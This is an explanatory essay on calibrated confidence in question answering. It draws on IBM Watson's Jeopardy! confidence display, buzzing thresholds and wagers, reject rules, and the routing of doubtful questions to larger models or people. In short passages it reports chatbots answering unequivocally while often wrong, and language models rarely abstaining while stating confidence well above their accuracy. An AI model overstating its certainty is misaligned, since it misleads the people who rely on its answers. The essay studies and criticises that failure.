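# Calibrated confidence in question answering: Watson's Jeopardy! panel and why AI systems should know how sure they are

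## What did Watson's confidence panel show?

Question-answering systems are computer systems that answer questions asked in ordinary language. A system's confidence is its estimate, from 0 to 100%, of the probability that its answer is correct. These estimates usually aren't displayed, but millions of television viewers could see them on screen in February 2011, when IBM's question-answering system Watson played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably the show's two best human players up to then.

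David Ferrucci led the IBM team that spent four years building Watson. The system could not see or hear, and it had no internet connection during play. It received each clue as text at the moment its two opponents saw it. It then searched a store of encyclopedias, textbooks and news archives and generated several hundred candidate answers (Berwald, 2011, *IBM Puts Supercomputer In ‘Jeopardy!’*). The match consisted of two games televised over three evenings. Watson won with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

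### The rules that matter

Members of the IBM team set out the rules in Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*. A game has two main rounds of thirty clues, each clue with a dollar value. The host reads a clue aloud, and when he finishes, any player may "buzz in" by pressing a signaling device. The first to buzz gets to answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score. A wrong answer subtracts the same amount and reopens the clue to the other players. (Clues take the form of statements and players respond with questions, which is why Watson's answers begin with "What is".)

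A player who stays silent loses nothing, so on most clues the decision to answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right. But players must answer two kinds of clue, however poor their best guess. Three squares in each game hide a "Daily Double", which only the player who picked the square may answer, after betting at least $5. The game ends with a single clue called Final Jeopardy. Players see the category and write down secret bets before they see the clue, then have thirty seconds to write an answer.

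### Three answers and a line

On ordinary clues, viewers saw a panel with Watson's three best candidate answers, each with a bar and a percentage showing Watson's confidence in it. A line across the bars marked the threshold, the confidence Watson needed in its top answer to buzz. In *Knowing what it knows*, the IBM researcher Jon Lenchner gave 50% as the usual threshold, though it moved with the state of the game.

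The panel's three bars showed only the top answers from Watson's list of hundreds of candidates. Nedeff, a researcher for the National Archives of Game Show History, mistakenly writes that Watson gathered three potential answers for each clue, which is the number the panel displayed.

The set had a second, cruder confidence display, a screen at Watson's podium with a globe-like emblem that changed color. It turned orange when Watson's confidence was low and another color when it was high. Nosowitz, in *In Warmup Match, Jeopardy All-Stars Defeated By IBM’s Supercomputer Watson*, remembered that color as blue, while IBM describes it as green. The emblem showed viewers roughly how sure Watson was of one answer, but not what else it had considered.

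The panel's second and third answers helped show why Watson made mistakes. At a practice round in January 2011, Nosowitz found them "usually dramatically incorrect" and inferred that Watson typically failed by misreading what a clue called for. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* describes a similar mistake on the second night of the broadcast, when Watson treated a clue that called for an art period as though it called for an artist. The correct answer was on the panel with a low percentage, so viewers could see that Watson had found it but not ranked it first. They could not have distinguished this from complete ignorance if they had seen only the wrong answer.

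The display in IBM's laboratory had been longer, with five answers and a bar beside each. Clive Thompson described it in a New York Times article of June 2010 after visiting, and Isegoria's *What is IBM’s Watson Supercomputer?* (2010) reprints the passage. One clue asked for the Michael Jackson hit whose video thousands of prisoners in the Philippines had re-enacted. "Thriller" stood at roughly 80%, while "Music video", "Billie Jean", "Smooth Criminal" and "MTV" had very short bars. Watson buzzed first, answered "Thriller" and won $800. Here the wrong answers were sensible, all related to Michael Jackson and his videos, and the gap between the first bar and the rest showed that Watson had only one strong candidate.

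### Why Ferrucci wanted it on screen

According to a Slate article of September 2025, Ferrucci came to see the value of the confidence panel when his daughter asked whether a silent Watson had crashed. Without the panel, viewers couldn't tell whether Watson had stopped working or just lacked confidence in its answers. The panel let them see when the bars for all three candidate answers fell short of the threshold, which meant that Watson was working but not confident enough to answer.

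Briefly's *Jeopardy!'s Most Infamous Moment Haunted the Show's Fans*, a digest of the same article, describes what Ferrucci did with it next. One morning in 2010, Alex Trebek, the show's host, came to IBM to inspect the system. Plans for a televised contest were well under way, but Trebek had not yet seen the machine, and the project needed his approval. Ferrucci had set up the display to show the top three guesses with a confidence figure for each, and was eager for Trebek to see it. Trebek watched several practice games and later hosted two himself.

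Ferrucci had two reasons for caring about the feature besides the confusion over silence. He thought it proved that Watson was reasoning and not just spitting out answers. That seems too strong, because the bars show only the result of weighing the candidates, not the evidence that went into it. He also thought that later users, in medicine for example, would want to know more than Watson's best guess. They would want to know whether it was 95% confident or only 30%, and whether such figures matched how often it was right.

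### How to read the bars

Each percentage was Watson's estimate of how likely one candidate was to be correct, made separately from the others. Watson scored its candidates in parallel by comparing the evidence for each with its record on earlier answers, and it did not adjust the scores to total 100%. The three figures could therefore add up to much less than 100%, as happened when Watson had found no good answer, or to more than 100%, which viewers noticed was often the case.

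A total above 100% is, strictly speaking, a mistake. A clue has one correct answer, so the candidates' true probabilities cannot add up to more than 100% unless two candidates are different wordings of the same answer. Two different answers to one clue, for example, cannot both have a 60% chance of being correct. The 60% figure may still be right on average, because candidates rated at 60% on clues where they have no strong rival may be correct more than 60% of the time.

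Chris Welty, another IBM researcher on the project, explained the figures at a public discussion at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the week of the broadcasts. He said that when Watson gives an answer at 50% confidence, it is right half the time, and at 80% confidence it is wrong 20% of the time. This agreement between confidence and success rate is called calibration. To check it at 70%, one would collect all the answers that Watson gave at about 70% confidence and count how many were correct. Watson is calibrated at that level if about seven in ten were. A single answer is little evidence of calibration, since even a calibrated system gets about three in ten of its 70% answers wrong.

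Welty's account made Watson sound slightly better calibrated than it was. Tesauro and colleagues report that the system tended to be a little overconfident around 50%, meaning that its average confidence there was higher than the share of its answers that were right. Watson's threshold for buzzing was usually near 50% too, so the error affected the close calls, where a few percentage points decided whether it buzzed.

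To be useful, confidence figures need discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system that gets 70 of 100 clues right and shows 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its bars don't help a viewer tell a good answer from a bad one. A second system might also get 70 right, but show 90% on 50 of the clues, where it is right 45 times, and 50% on the other 50, where it is right 25 times. It is equally well calibrated, and a viewer can tell which of its answers deserve more trust.

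A system can also discriminate between better and worse answers without being well calibrated. Suppose the system with two levels of confidence showed 100% and 80% instead of 90% and 50%. Its discrimination would not change, since the better group of answers would still have the higher figure. But its average confidence would be 90% with only 70% of its answers right, and anyone who believed the numbers would trust it too much.

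Discrimination also makes a threshold useful. With a threshold of 60%, the system that shows either 90% or 50% will attempt the fifty clues at 90%, get 45 of them right, and abstain on the clues at 50%, meaning it will decline to answer or say that it does not know. But the system that shows 70% every time will answer every clue if the threshold is 60% and none if it is 75%.

### Toronto

The best-known moment of the match came in Final Jeopardy at the end of the first game, when Watson could not abstain. The category was U.S. Cities, and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" Jennings and Rutter both gave the correct answer, Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway.

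Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, reported that many in the television audience guffawed. IBM's researchers explained that the five question marks were a deliberate signal of very low confidence. But the broadcast did not show the confidence panel during Final Jeopardy, so viewers saw the question marks without any numbers. Many assumed that Watson believed its answer, a misunderstanding repeated in the title of Time's article, *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on ‘Jeopardy!’?*

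The figures came out afterwards. Mind Matters' *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?* (2019) gives them as 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago, quoting Stephen Baker, a journalist who followed the project from inside IBM and wrote a book about it. Members of the team gave about 13% and 11% at the discussions at Rensselaer that week. Rashid (2011), in *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, instead put Watson's confidence at about 30%, but may have confused the clue with a Daily Double from the same game, on which Watson had 32%. Baker's figures seem more reliable, and on either account Watson would have stayed silent on an ordinary clue.

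If the panel had been on screen, the audience would have seen two short bars of nearly equal length, with Toronto at 14% and Chicago just behind. Answers that a calibrated system gives with 14% confidence are wrong about six times in seven. The sensible reading is that Watson had no answer and gave one only because the rules required it.

IBM had worried about embarrassing errors like this one, and a group inside the project called the "dumb team" tried to steer Watson away from them. Baker told Roell, in *The best books on Watson*, that IBM considered having Watson say "I don't know" instead of guessing. In Final Jeopardy, that would have lowered its average score. A player who says "I don't know" loses the bet just as a player who answers wrongly does, so even a 14% chance of being right is worth taking. The guess put IBM's reputation at risk, which the score did not measure.

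Watson also had to guess on the Daily Double about items stolen from a museum in 2003. Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2* noted that its confidence, 32%, was well below the level at which it would buzz. Watson announced "I'm going to guess" and happened to be right. People remember the other forced guess, which came with a row of question marks instead of a spoken warning.

Watson bet only $947 on Final Jeopardy, based on the scores and an estimate of how well it would do in the category. It had $36,681 to its nearest rival's $5,400 before the bet, and finished the game with $35,734, far ahead of Rutter's $10,400. Several reports instead attribute the small bet to Watson's low confidence in its answer, Toronto. According to Rashid, Ferrucci praised it as intelligent betting by a system that knew it did not know the answer, and Discover carried a similar explanation. But Watson placed the bet before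 it saw the clue, so doubt about Toronto could not have affected the amount.

Watson's low confidence does not entirely excuse its answer. Ferrucci explained that Watson gave the category title little weight because its data held many clues under titles like U.S. Cities whose answers were countries, people or European cities. That is a fair account of how Toronto stayed on the list, but a person who had no idea of the answer would still have guessed an American city. The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* calls the answer a "howler", one that people can tell is wrong without knowing the right one, and argues that such errors make them doubt everything else a system says. Displaying the 14% would have partly addressed that complaint by showing that Watson rated this answer far below the ones it buzzed in on, but it would not have supplied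 the missing common sense.

Most people who ask a computer questions today use a chatbot. Chatbots run on language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and that write replies piece by piece using those predictions. Chatbots usually don't say how confident they are in an answer. *Can AI and People Play Nice*, an article in the University of Maryland's magazine *Terp*, describes their answers as crisp and often unequivocal even though they are often wrong.

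## What can a system do with a confidence figure that it cannot do with a bare answer?

A system that produces only answers has no good way to choose which questions to skip. With a confidence figure, it can skip the ones it would probably get wrong. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown et al., 2010) shows how much this helps by comparing two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of questions right if they answered them all.

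Suppose two systems can each answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly, and each attempts only the 50 on which its confidence is highest. The first system has perfect confidence estimates, meaning that every right answer gets a higher figure than every wrong one. Its 50 questions include all 40 that it can get right, so 80% of its answers are correct. The second system's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so about 40% of its answers are correct.

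The comparison uses precision, the share of attempted questions that a system answers correctly, and coverage, the share of all questions that it attempts (called "percent answered" in IBM's papers). Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage. It also raises precision if correct answers tend to get higher confidence figures than wrong ones.

On a hundred *Jeopardy!* clues worth $1,000 each, the two systems would each have 40 right answers. The first could attempt only the 40 it gets right and win $40,000. The second would lose an average of $200 per attempt, so it could do no better than stay silent and finish with nothing.

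IBM's existing question-answering system, PIQUANT, was closer to the second. The team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tested it on 500 clues. Its precision was 47% on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, against 13% over all the clues. Its confidence carried some information, but slightly more than half of its most confident answers were still wrong.

Watson needed both wide coverage and informative confidence, and two simpler systems each lacked one. The first used text search and treated the search engine's scores as confidence. It got more clues right overall than the second, which looked answers up in databases, but its precision barely rose when it attempted fewer clues. The database system's confidence was more informative when it could match a clue to its records, but it could match few clues.

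The winners of nearly 2,000 past games set the standard for Watson to beat. They typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues, with 85% to 95% precision. During his 74-game winning streak in 2004, Ken Jennings averaged 92% precision while answering 62% of the clues. When answering 70% of the clues, Watson reached about 70% precision by the end of 2008 and about 85% by 2010.

Jennings's 62% coverage counts only the clues on which he beat two opponents to the buzzer, while IBM measured Watson's 70% without any competition, so Watson's higher figure does not mean that it knew more. Better answers would also have raised Watson's precision, so the rise from 70% to 85% does not show that its confidence estimates improved.

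### When to answer

The best threshold depends on what right and wrong answers are worth. Suppose that a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L, and silence changes nothing. A system with confidence c then gains G with probability c and loses L with probability 1 − c, so answering changes its score on average by

cG − (1 − c)L

Answering has a positive expected value when the confidence c is greater than L/(G + L), where G is the gain from a right answer and L is the loss from a wrong one, both compared with staying silent. On an ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue, a player gains or loses the same amount, so the threshold is 50% whatever the clue is worth. If a wrong answer lost four times what a right one earned, the threshold would be 80%. In Final Jeopardy, a wrong answer loses no more than silence does, so the threshold is zero.

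A separate program can apply this rule for a system that doesn't apply it itself. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten language models from 2025 the penalty for a wrong answer, which was as high as 100 times the reward for a right one. The models almost never abstained, even when the rule required abstaining on most questions. The researchers then overrode the models' choices by applying the rule to their stated confidence. When the penalty was at least ten times the reward, this raised all ten models' scores on HLE, a set of very hard questions.

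But all ten still scored below zero, the score they would have got by never answering. Their stated confidence was so far above their success rate that the rule let through many answers it should have blocked. The rule works only if the confidence figures are already calibrated.

### Why Watson could afford to guess

By default, Watson buzzed when its confidence reached 50%. Buzzing at that level worsens Watson's position, because on average its own score stays the same while an opponent's probably rises. Staying silent is worse, because it gives the opponents a better chance to score. Tesauro and colleagues report that the threshold surprised many of the former contestants who played practice games against Watson, and some objected vociferously. They seemed to sense that buzzing at 50% would worsen Watson's position on average.

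The IBM researchers worked out how much worse by measuring gains and losses in percentage points of the chance to win the game, which they estimated from simulations. Their example is a $1,000 clue early in the first round, with average human players:

- A right answer raises the player's chance of winning by G, about 3.25 points.
- Silence changes it by N, about −0.86 points, because an opponent may answer correctly.
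- A wrong answer changes it by N − G. The player loses about as much as a right answer would have gained, and the opponents then get their turn at the clue.

Buzzing is at least as good as silence when

cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N

Multiplying out the left side and canceling N leaves c(2G − N) ≥ G, so the threshold is G/(2G − N). With these figures it is 3.25/7.36, or about 0.44. The researchers also ran a version in which the players' knowledge and buzzing were unrelated. N was −0.96 in that version, and the threshold was again about 0.44.

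This is the earlier rule with gains and losses measured against silence. A right answer gains G − N, or 4.11 points, and a wrong one loses G, or 3.25 points. Using 4.11 as the gain and 3.25 as the loss in L/(G + L) gives 0.44 again.

A fuller simulation also gave 0.44 for $1,000 clues, and 0.42 for $200 clues, which are easier and so riskier to leave to an opponent. The threshold rose sharply after an opponent answered wrongly. On a $1,000 clue, a player needed an initial confidence of about 67% to try after one mistake and 78% after two. People tend to miss the same clues, so an opponent's mistake is a reason to doubt one's own answer. In the simulation, a player who started at 80% should have been only about 50% sure after both opponents failed. When the simulation treated players' errors as unrelated, which is how the team modeled Watson against humans, the thresholds after a mistake stayed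 close to 50%.

Watson kept its usual threshold near 50% anyway. Tesauro and colleagues admit they had no analysis showing this was the best value, but they give two reasons it may have been prudent. One is that Watson's wrong answers often gave away the right one. If a clue asks for a New Jersey university and the host rejects "Princeton", the next player can be fairly sure of "Rutgers". The other is that Watson was slightly overconfident near 50%.

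They don't give the size of that overconfidence, but suppose that Watson's answers at 50% confidence were right only 45% of the time. On a $1,000 clue, it would lose $100 on average instead of breaking even. By the simulation's measure, buzzing would still be very slightly better than silence, since 45% is above the 44% threshold. If Watson had used 44% as its threshold, however, the same overconfidence would have let in answers that were right only 39% of the time. Each would have lowered its chance of winning by about 0.4 percentage points compared with silence. So the higher threshold left some room for error.

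Small errors in confidence lose little money near the threshold, because answering and staying silent are worth almost the same there. Large errors can lose much more, since an answer shown with 50% confidence but right only 20% of the time would lose $600 on average on the same clue.

### The last clue

Late in the game, a few hundred dollars can decide whether a player still has any chance of winning. Final Jeopardy lets players at most double their scores, so a leader with more than twice anyone else's score cannot lose if they bet sensibly. Players call this a lockout. When a game is close to a lockout, the effect of a right or wrong answer on a player's chance of winning can have little to do with the clue's dollar value.

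In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 before the last regular clue, which was worth $800, and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800. The best confidence threshold for buzzing was zero. A right answer would have secured the game. Whether Watson answered wrong or stayed silent, the player in second place would have needed to buzz and answer correctly to avoid a lockout, so a wrong guess was no worse than silence.

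Tesauro and colleagues also calculated how the threshold changes with Watson's score when the last clue is worth $2,000 and its opponents have $13,000 and $6,600:

| Watson's score | Threshold | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just below $13,000 | 12% | A right answer takes the lead, and a wrong one leaves Watson second, where it already was |
| Just above $13,000 | 65% | A wrong answer gives up the lead |
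| $23,000 | Never buzz | Even a right answer is not enough for a lockout |
| $25,000 | Zero | A right answer gives a lockout, and a wrong one costs nothing that matters |
| $27,000 | Some confidence needed | Watson has a lockout, which it could lose by answering wrongly or by letting the second player answer correctly |
| $29,000 | Zero | Watson keeps its lockout after a wrong answer unless the second player then answers correctly, which would also break it if Watson were silent |

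The jump from 12% to 65% comes from a difference of a few dollars in Watson's score. The clue and Watson's confidence in its answer could be the same in both cases.

People find these cases hard under pressure. In another practice game, Watson got the last clue wrong and fell to $23,200. A former *Jeopardy!* champion with $12,800 then buzzed, also answered wrong, and lost $2,000, which locked the champion out of the game. A right answer would not have improved the champion's prospects in Final Jeopardy, so it was better to stay silent, however sure the champion was. A good strategy also has to recognize such cases.

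### How much to bet

A threshold uses only one fact about a confidence figure, whether it is high enough. A bet can make use of the whole number. Tesauro (2011), in *Watson’s wagering strategies*, reduces the choice of a Daily Double bet to two questions: how likely the player is to answer correctly, and how much the bet would raise or lower the player's chance of winning in each case. If p is the probability of a right answer and V is the chance of winning from a given score, then a bet of b is worth

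p × V(score + b) + (1 − p) × V(score − b)

Watson had to bet before seeing the clue, so it estimated p, its chance of answering correctly, from how many earlier clues in the same category it had got right and wrong.

Tesauro and colleagues apply the formula to a human contestant who found the game's last Daily Double with $10,400, against opponents with $11,400 and $9,400. The contestant bet $1,000, answered correctly and went on to win, but the researchers think the bet was much too small. They estimate that the contestant's confidence was at least 70%, because the clue was of a fairly easy type and the contestant had already answered one correctly in that category.

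| Bet | Chance of winning if right | Chance of winning if wrong | Chance of winning at 70% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 39% | 31% | 36.6% |
| $10,400 | 70% | 3% | 49.9% |

The last column is 0.7 times the first percentage plus 0.3 times the second. Betting everything would probably have lost the contestant the game if the answer was wrong, but it raised the overall chance of winning by 13.3 percentage points. With these figures, the larger bet is better at any confidence above about 47%. The contestant therefore needed only good reason to think that a right answer was more likely than not, rather than a precise estimate.

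Watson's bets depended heavily on its confidence. In one practice game, it had $11,000 and its opponents had $4,200 each when it found a Daily Double. It had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly. Its confidence was 75%, and the bet that gave it the best chance of winning the game was about $9,300. At 45% confidence, that bet would have been $5, the minimum, and at 85%, the full $11,000.

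Watson actually bet $6,700, because the team had made it accept a slightly lower expected chance of winning to limit the damage from a wrong answer. Here, that caution lowered its expected chance of winning from 76.6% to 76.4%, but kept its chance more than 10 percentage points higher if the answer turned out to be wrong.

The team's simulations offer the clearest measure of what confidence added. With betting rules that ignored confidence, Watson won 61% of simulated games. A neural network trained to judge positions raised this to 64%, even though it assumed the same confidence for every Daily Double. When the simulation let confidence vary from one Daily Double to the next, as in live play, Watson won 67%. The last three percentage points came from knowing when it was likely to be right, which Watson used on only one or two bets per game.

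eWeek reported that Watson made Daily Double bets of $2,127 and $367, and quoted the host as calling it "capable of some weird wagers". Watson could choose such amounts because the team had made the program fast enough to consider bets that were not multiples of $100. In the second game's Final Jeopardy, Watson bet $17,973. It already had a lockout and could bet that much without risking the match, so the large bet did not indicate unusual confidence.

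### Chow's rule

Engineers faced the same choice decades earlier with machines that read printed characters. A machine that can't make out a character can either guess or reject it, usually leaving it for someone to check. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out the best rule for deciding when to reject.

Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and a rejection carries a penalty of r. Answering with confidence c then has an average penalty of 1 − c, so the machine should answer when 1 − c is less than r, that is, when c is greater than 1 − r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection penalty of 0.2, where the machine should answer only if its confidence is above 80%. The *Jeopardy!* rule gives the same threshold. Compared with rejecting, a right answer lowers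 the penalty by r and a wrong one raises it by 1 − r, so G is r, L is 1 − r, and L/(G + L) is 1 − r.

Declining to answer can also do harm. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that if this harm is greater than that of the errors from always answering, the machine should always answer.

A hospital and a quiz player can apply different thresholds to the same confidence figure, and Watson's threshold could drop to zero on the last clue without any change in how it estimated its confidence. A system that reports only "sure" or "not sure" has already fixed the threshold for everyone who uses it. That is enough for Chow's rule as long as the harm from a wrong answer and from no answer stays the same, because with the threshold at 80%, a confidence of 88% leads to the same decision as 96%.

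Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from changes in the share of rejected cases as the threshold varies. This requires accurate probabilities but no list of correct answers. For example, a hundred answers given at a calibrated 90% should include about ten errors. A user can plan for those errors before anyone checks the answers, which would not be possible with bare answers alone.

### Passing a question on

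A *Jeopardy!* player who stays silent leaves the clue to a rival, but in most other settings a system that doubts its answer can pass the question to a person or a stronger system for help. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a chain in which a small language model answers first, a larger one takes over if the small one's confidence is too low, and a human expert gets the questions that remain too uncertain. The paper evaluates the chain by its errors, its computing costs and how often it needs the expert, with a price on each, so the cost of a rejection in Chow's rule becomes, in effect, the price of the expert's time.

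Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, measured how much confidence figures could reduce the checking that reviewers of medical research have to do. Li's model reads a report of a clinical trial and judges whether a treatment significantly raised, significantly lowered, or did not significantly change an outcome. It was wrong on about 7.3% of the test questions. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, only 2.6% were wrong. About a quarter of the remaining answers were therefore wrong, so a reviewer who checked only that fifth would find most of the errors.

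*HARISSA* (2026), a system for checking answers from language models that run on a user's own device, gave a similar result on medical exam questions. By passing 8.7% of the questions to a person, it avoided 32% of the wrong answers it would otherwise have given, nearly four times as many as if it had picked the same share at random. The practical benefit depends on how well the person answers those questions.

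Passing only the questions a small model is unsure about to a larger one can save money as well as reduce errors. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this at Khan Academy on 2,100 decisions about whether high-school students had shown they understood a point in mathematics. Three experts had judged each case, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. If its confidence was below 77%, the verdict of the larger Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Haiku's.

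Only 7% of the decisions went to the larger model. Burleigh measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The small model alone scored 0.783 and the larger one alone 0.819. The combination scored 0.802 and cost 76% less than using the larger model every time. The small model's confidence was a good guide to which cases were hard. Its kappa was 0.831 on the decisions it kept and would have been 0.211 on those it passed to the larger model.

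The saving is much clearer than the effect on quality. Burleigh found no statistically detectable loss compared with the larger model, but the range of uncertainty includes a loss of 0.039, which is larger than the entire 0.036 gap between the two models. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the larger model's small advantage the combination kept.

Two other pairs of models show what happens when the confidence figures are poor. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave almost every verdict nearly the same high confidence, using only three different values. No threshold could separate its good verdicts from its bad ones well enough to match the larger Gemini model. GPT-5.4 nano's confidence tended to be higher for good verdicts than for bad ones, but it was too low overall. At the threshold that Burleigh's procedure chose, 47% of the decisions went to the larger model. Quality didn't drop detectably,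 but the saving fell to 49%.

Passing a question on helps only if the recipient is more likely to get it right. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested pairs chosen from eight mostly older language models on five sets of questions. Two of the sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, ask for short facts much as *Jeopardy!* does. At the same budget, passing doubtful questions from a cheaper model to a more expensive one raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model. Adding a third model rarely helped. A low confidence figure often meant that the question was hard for every model, so the next one tended to get it wrong too.

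Li tested sending the least confident answers from an earlier version of the medical model to a general model almost eight times as large. This lowered the estimated accuracy at every referral rate tried because the larger model was worse at this task. Li's released model therefore answers every question itself and leaves the doubtful ones for a person to check.

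## How did Watson work out how sure it was?

Watson's confidence figures came from DeepQA, IBM's question-answering software. DeepQA gathered evidence about each candidate answer and expressed it as hundreds of numerical scores. A formula then combined a candidate's scores into one confidence figure. IBM had set the formula's weights by running the system on about 25,000 past *Jeopardy!* clues with known answers.

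Watson had to finish all this while the host read the clue, which took about three seconds on average. Ferrucci and colleagues report that an early version needed two hours per question on a single processor. They cut this to three to five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores.

### From a clue to a hundred candidates

One of their examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Nixon.

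DeepQA first identified the kind of answer a clue needed. Most clues contain a word for it, such as "country" or "maneuver", but about 12% don't, and this one has only "He". DeepQA then searched its stored texts and databases for material related to the clue and pulled out possible answers, such as document titles and names in passages.

At this point, including the right answer mattered more than keeping out wrong ones. IBM tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. If the right answer wasn't on the list, no later step could add it, and the best possible result was low confidence in every candidate.

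Several hundred candidates were too many to examine closely, so DeepQA first ran a few quick tests on all of them. One test estimated how likely each candidate was to be the right kind of thing. About 100 passed. The rest went straight to the final ranking with only the evidence DeepQA had already gathered.

For each candidate that passed, DeepQA searched again with the candidate's name added to the words of the clue. For Nixon, one of the passages it found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

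### Scoring the evidence

More than 50 programs, which IBM called scorers, then rated how well the evidence supported each candidate. One scorer counted the words a passage shared with the clue, giving rare words more credit. Another looked for the longest stretch of similar text, such as the date. Both gave Ford nearly the same score as Nixon, since the two names are in the same sentence. A scorer that compared the logical structure of the clue and the passage could distinguish the two men, because the answer is the person who received the pardon and the passage says Ford granted it.

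Other scorers checked facts about the candidates. One clue was about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, and Watson's two most likely candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A scorer that compared dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. The correct answer was Cervantes, who lived from 1547 to 1616.

Evidence could also conflict. The answer to the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country" is Argentina, but a simple search favors Bolivia because its border dispute with Chile was often in the news. Bolivia therefore scored well on popularity, while Argentina scored well on geography, on how closely passages matched the clue, and on the reliability of the sources. These scores together outweighed Bolivia's popularity, so Watson ranked Argentina higher.

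The scores had no common scale. Some were probabilities, some were counts, and some only put the evidence in a category. A passage-matching score of 3 and a date score of 0.5 can't simply be added. IBM's researchers thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to work out by hand the best way to combine so many scores.

### Putting the evidence for one answer together

A list of candidates often contains several names for the same answer. *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (Gondek, Lally and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a question that asks for a president from Massachusetts. One source might show that "John F. Kennedy" was a president and another that "Jack Kennedy" came from Massachusetts. If DeepQA treated the names as two candidates, each would have half the evidence, and both confidence estimates would be too low. DeepQA therefore merged such candidates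 before it estimated confidence.

DeepQA merged equivalent answers using rules about names and using tables of equivalent terms, many of them taken from Wikipedia. It sometimes merged answers that were not the same, such as "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy International Airport". After a merger, it had to choose which name to give as its answer, and a bad choice could replace a right answer with a wrong one. It usually kept the name that had ranked higher before the merger.

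In one practice game, this rule led Watson to answer "sword" to a clue about what the Lady of the Lake gave King Arthur. The host asked for something more specific. DeepQA had merged "sword" with "Excalibur" and recorded that "Excalibur" was more specific, so Watson could give the right answer.

Merging also meant combining scores. If five passages mention a candidate, a passage scorer produces five scores, but the final formula needs one. For scorers that gave high scores only to clear, direct evidence, taking the best score could work well. For many others, the team used a "decaying sum", which adds the highest score, half of the next, a quarter of the one after that, and so on. Three passages with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 would count as 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2. Extra passages help under this rule, but many weak ones can't easily outweigh a few good ones.

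### From scores to a percentage

The final formula is a standard statistical method called logistic regression. Murdock and Tesauro (2012), in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, describe it in two steps. Watson first multiplied each of a candidate's scores by a weight and added up the results:

E = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

Here the x's are the scores, the b's are the weights, and b₀ is a fixed starting value called the intercept. The total, E, measures the overall evidence for the candidate and can be any number, positive or negative. The second step turns it into a figure between 0 and 100%:

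confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

where e is a constant, about 2.718. If E is zero, the confidence is 50%. It approaches 100% as E rises and 0% as E falls.

Suppose, in a made-up example with only two scores, that the intercept is −3, the weight for matching passages is 2.5, and the weight for an answer being the right kind of thing is 1.5.

| Candidate | Passage score | Type score | E | Confidence |
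| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | −3 + 2.25 + 1.2 = 0.45 | 61% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | −3 + 0.75 + 0.75 = −1.5 | 18% |

The two figures add up to 79%, not 100%, because the formula runs separately for each candidate.

If either candidate's passage score rose by 0.1, its E would rise by 0.25. That would take candidate A from 61% to 67%, but candidate B only from 18% to 22%. For both candidates, the odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) would be multiplied by about 1.28, as they always are when E rises by 0.25.

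The real formula had many more scores, and IBM needed examples to set the weights. Gondek's team ran Watson on about 25,000 past clues, which produced 5.7 million pairs of a question and a candidate answer, or about 228 candidates per clue. Each pair had 550 features, the numbers that go into the formula. Each candidate was marked right (1) or wrong (0) using an answer key, and training adjusted the weights to bring the formula's results as close as possible to those marks. In Scientific American's *It's Your Virtual Assistant, Doc. Who Is Watson?*, Gondek compared Watson's training to a person taking a practice test.

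Because of this training, the output can serve as a probability, based on how often similar evidence pointed to a right answer in the past. If 61% of past candidates with a certain combination of scores were right, 61% is the figure that fits them best.

The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and several other methods, but logistic regression consistently did better. It had few settings to adjust, which was useful in a project that retrained the formula for thousands of experiments. Murdock and Tesauro found that DeepQA could use a single formula to rank the candidates and estimate confidence as well as it could with a separate formula for each, so Watson's top answer was the one with the highest confidence.

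### Four ways to improve the estimate

The system that played on television worked better than a single formula applied to the raw scores. Gondek and colleagues describe several additions, four of which make up most of the design.

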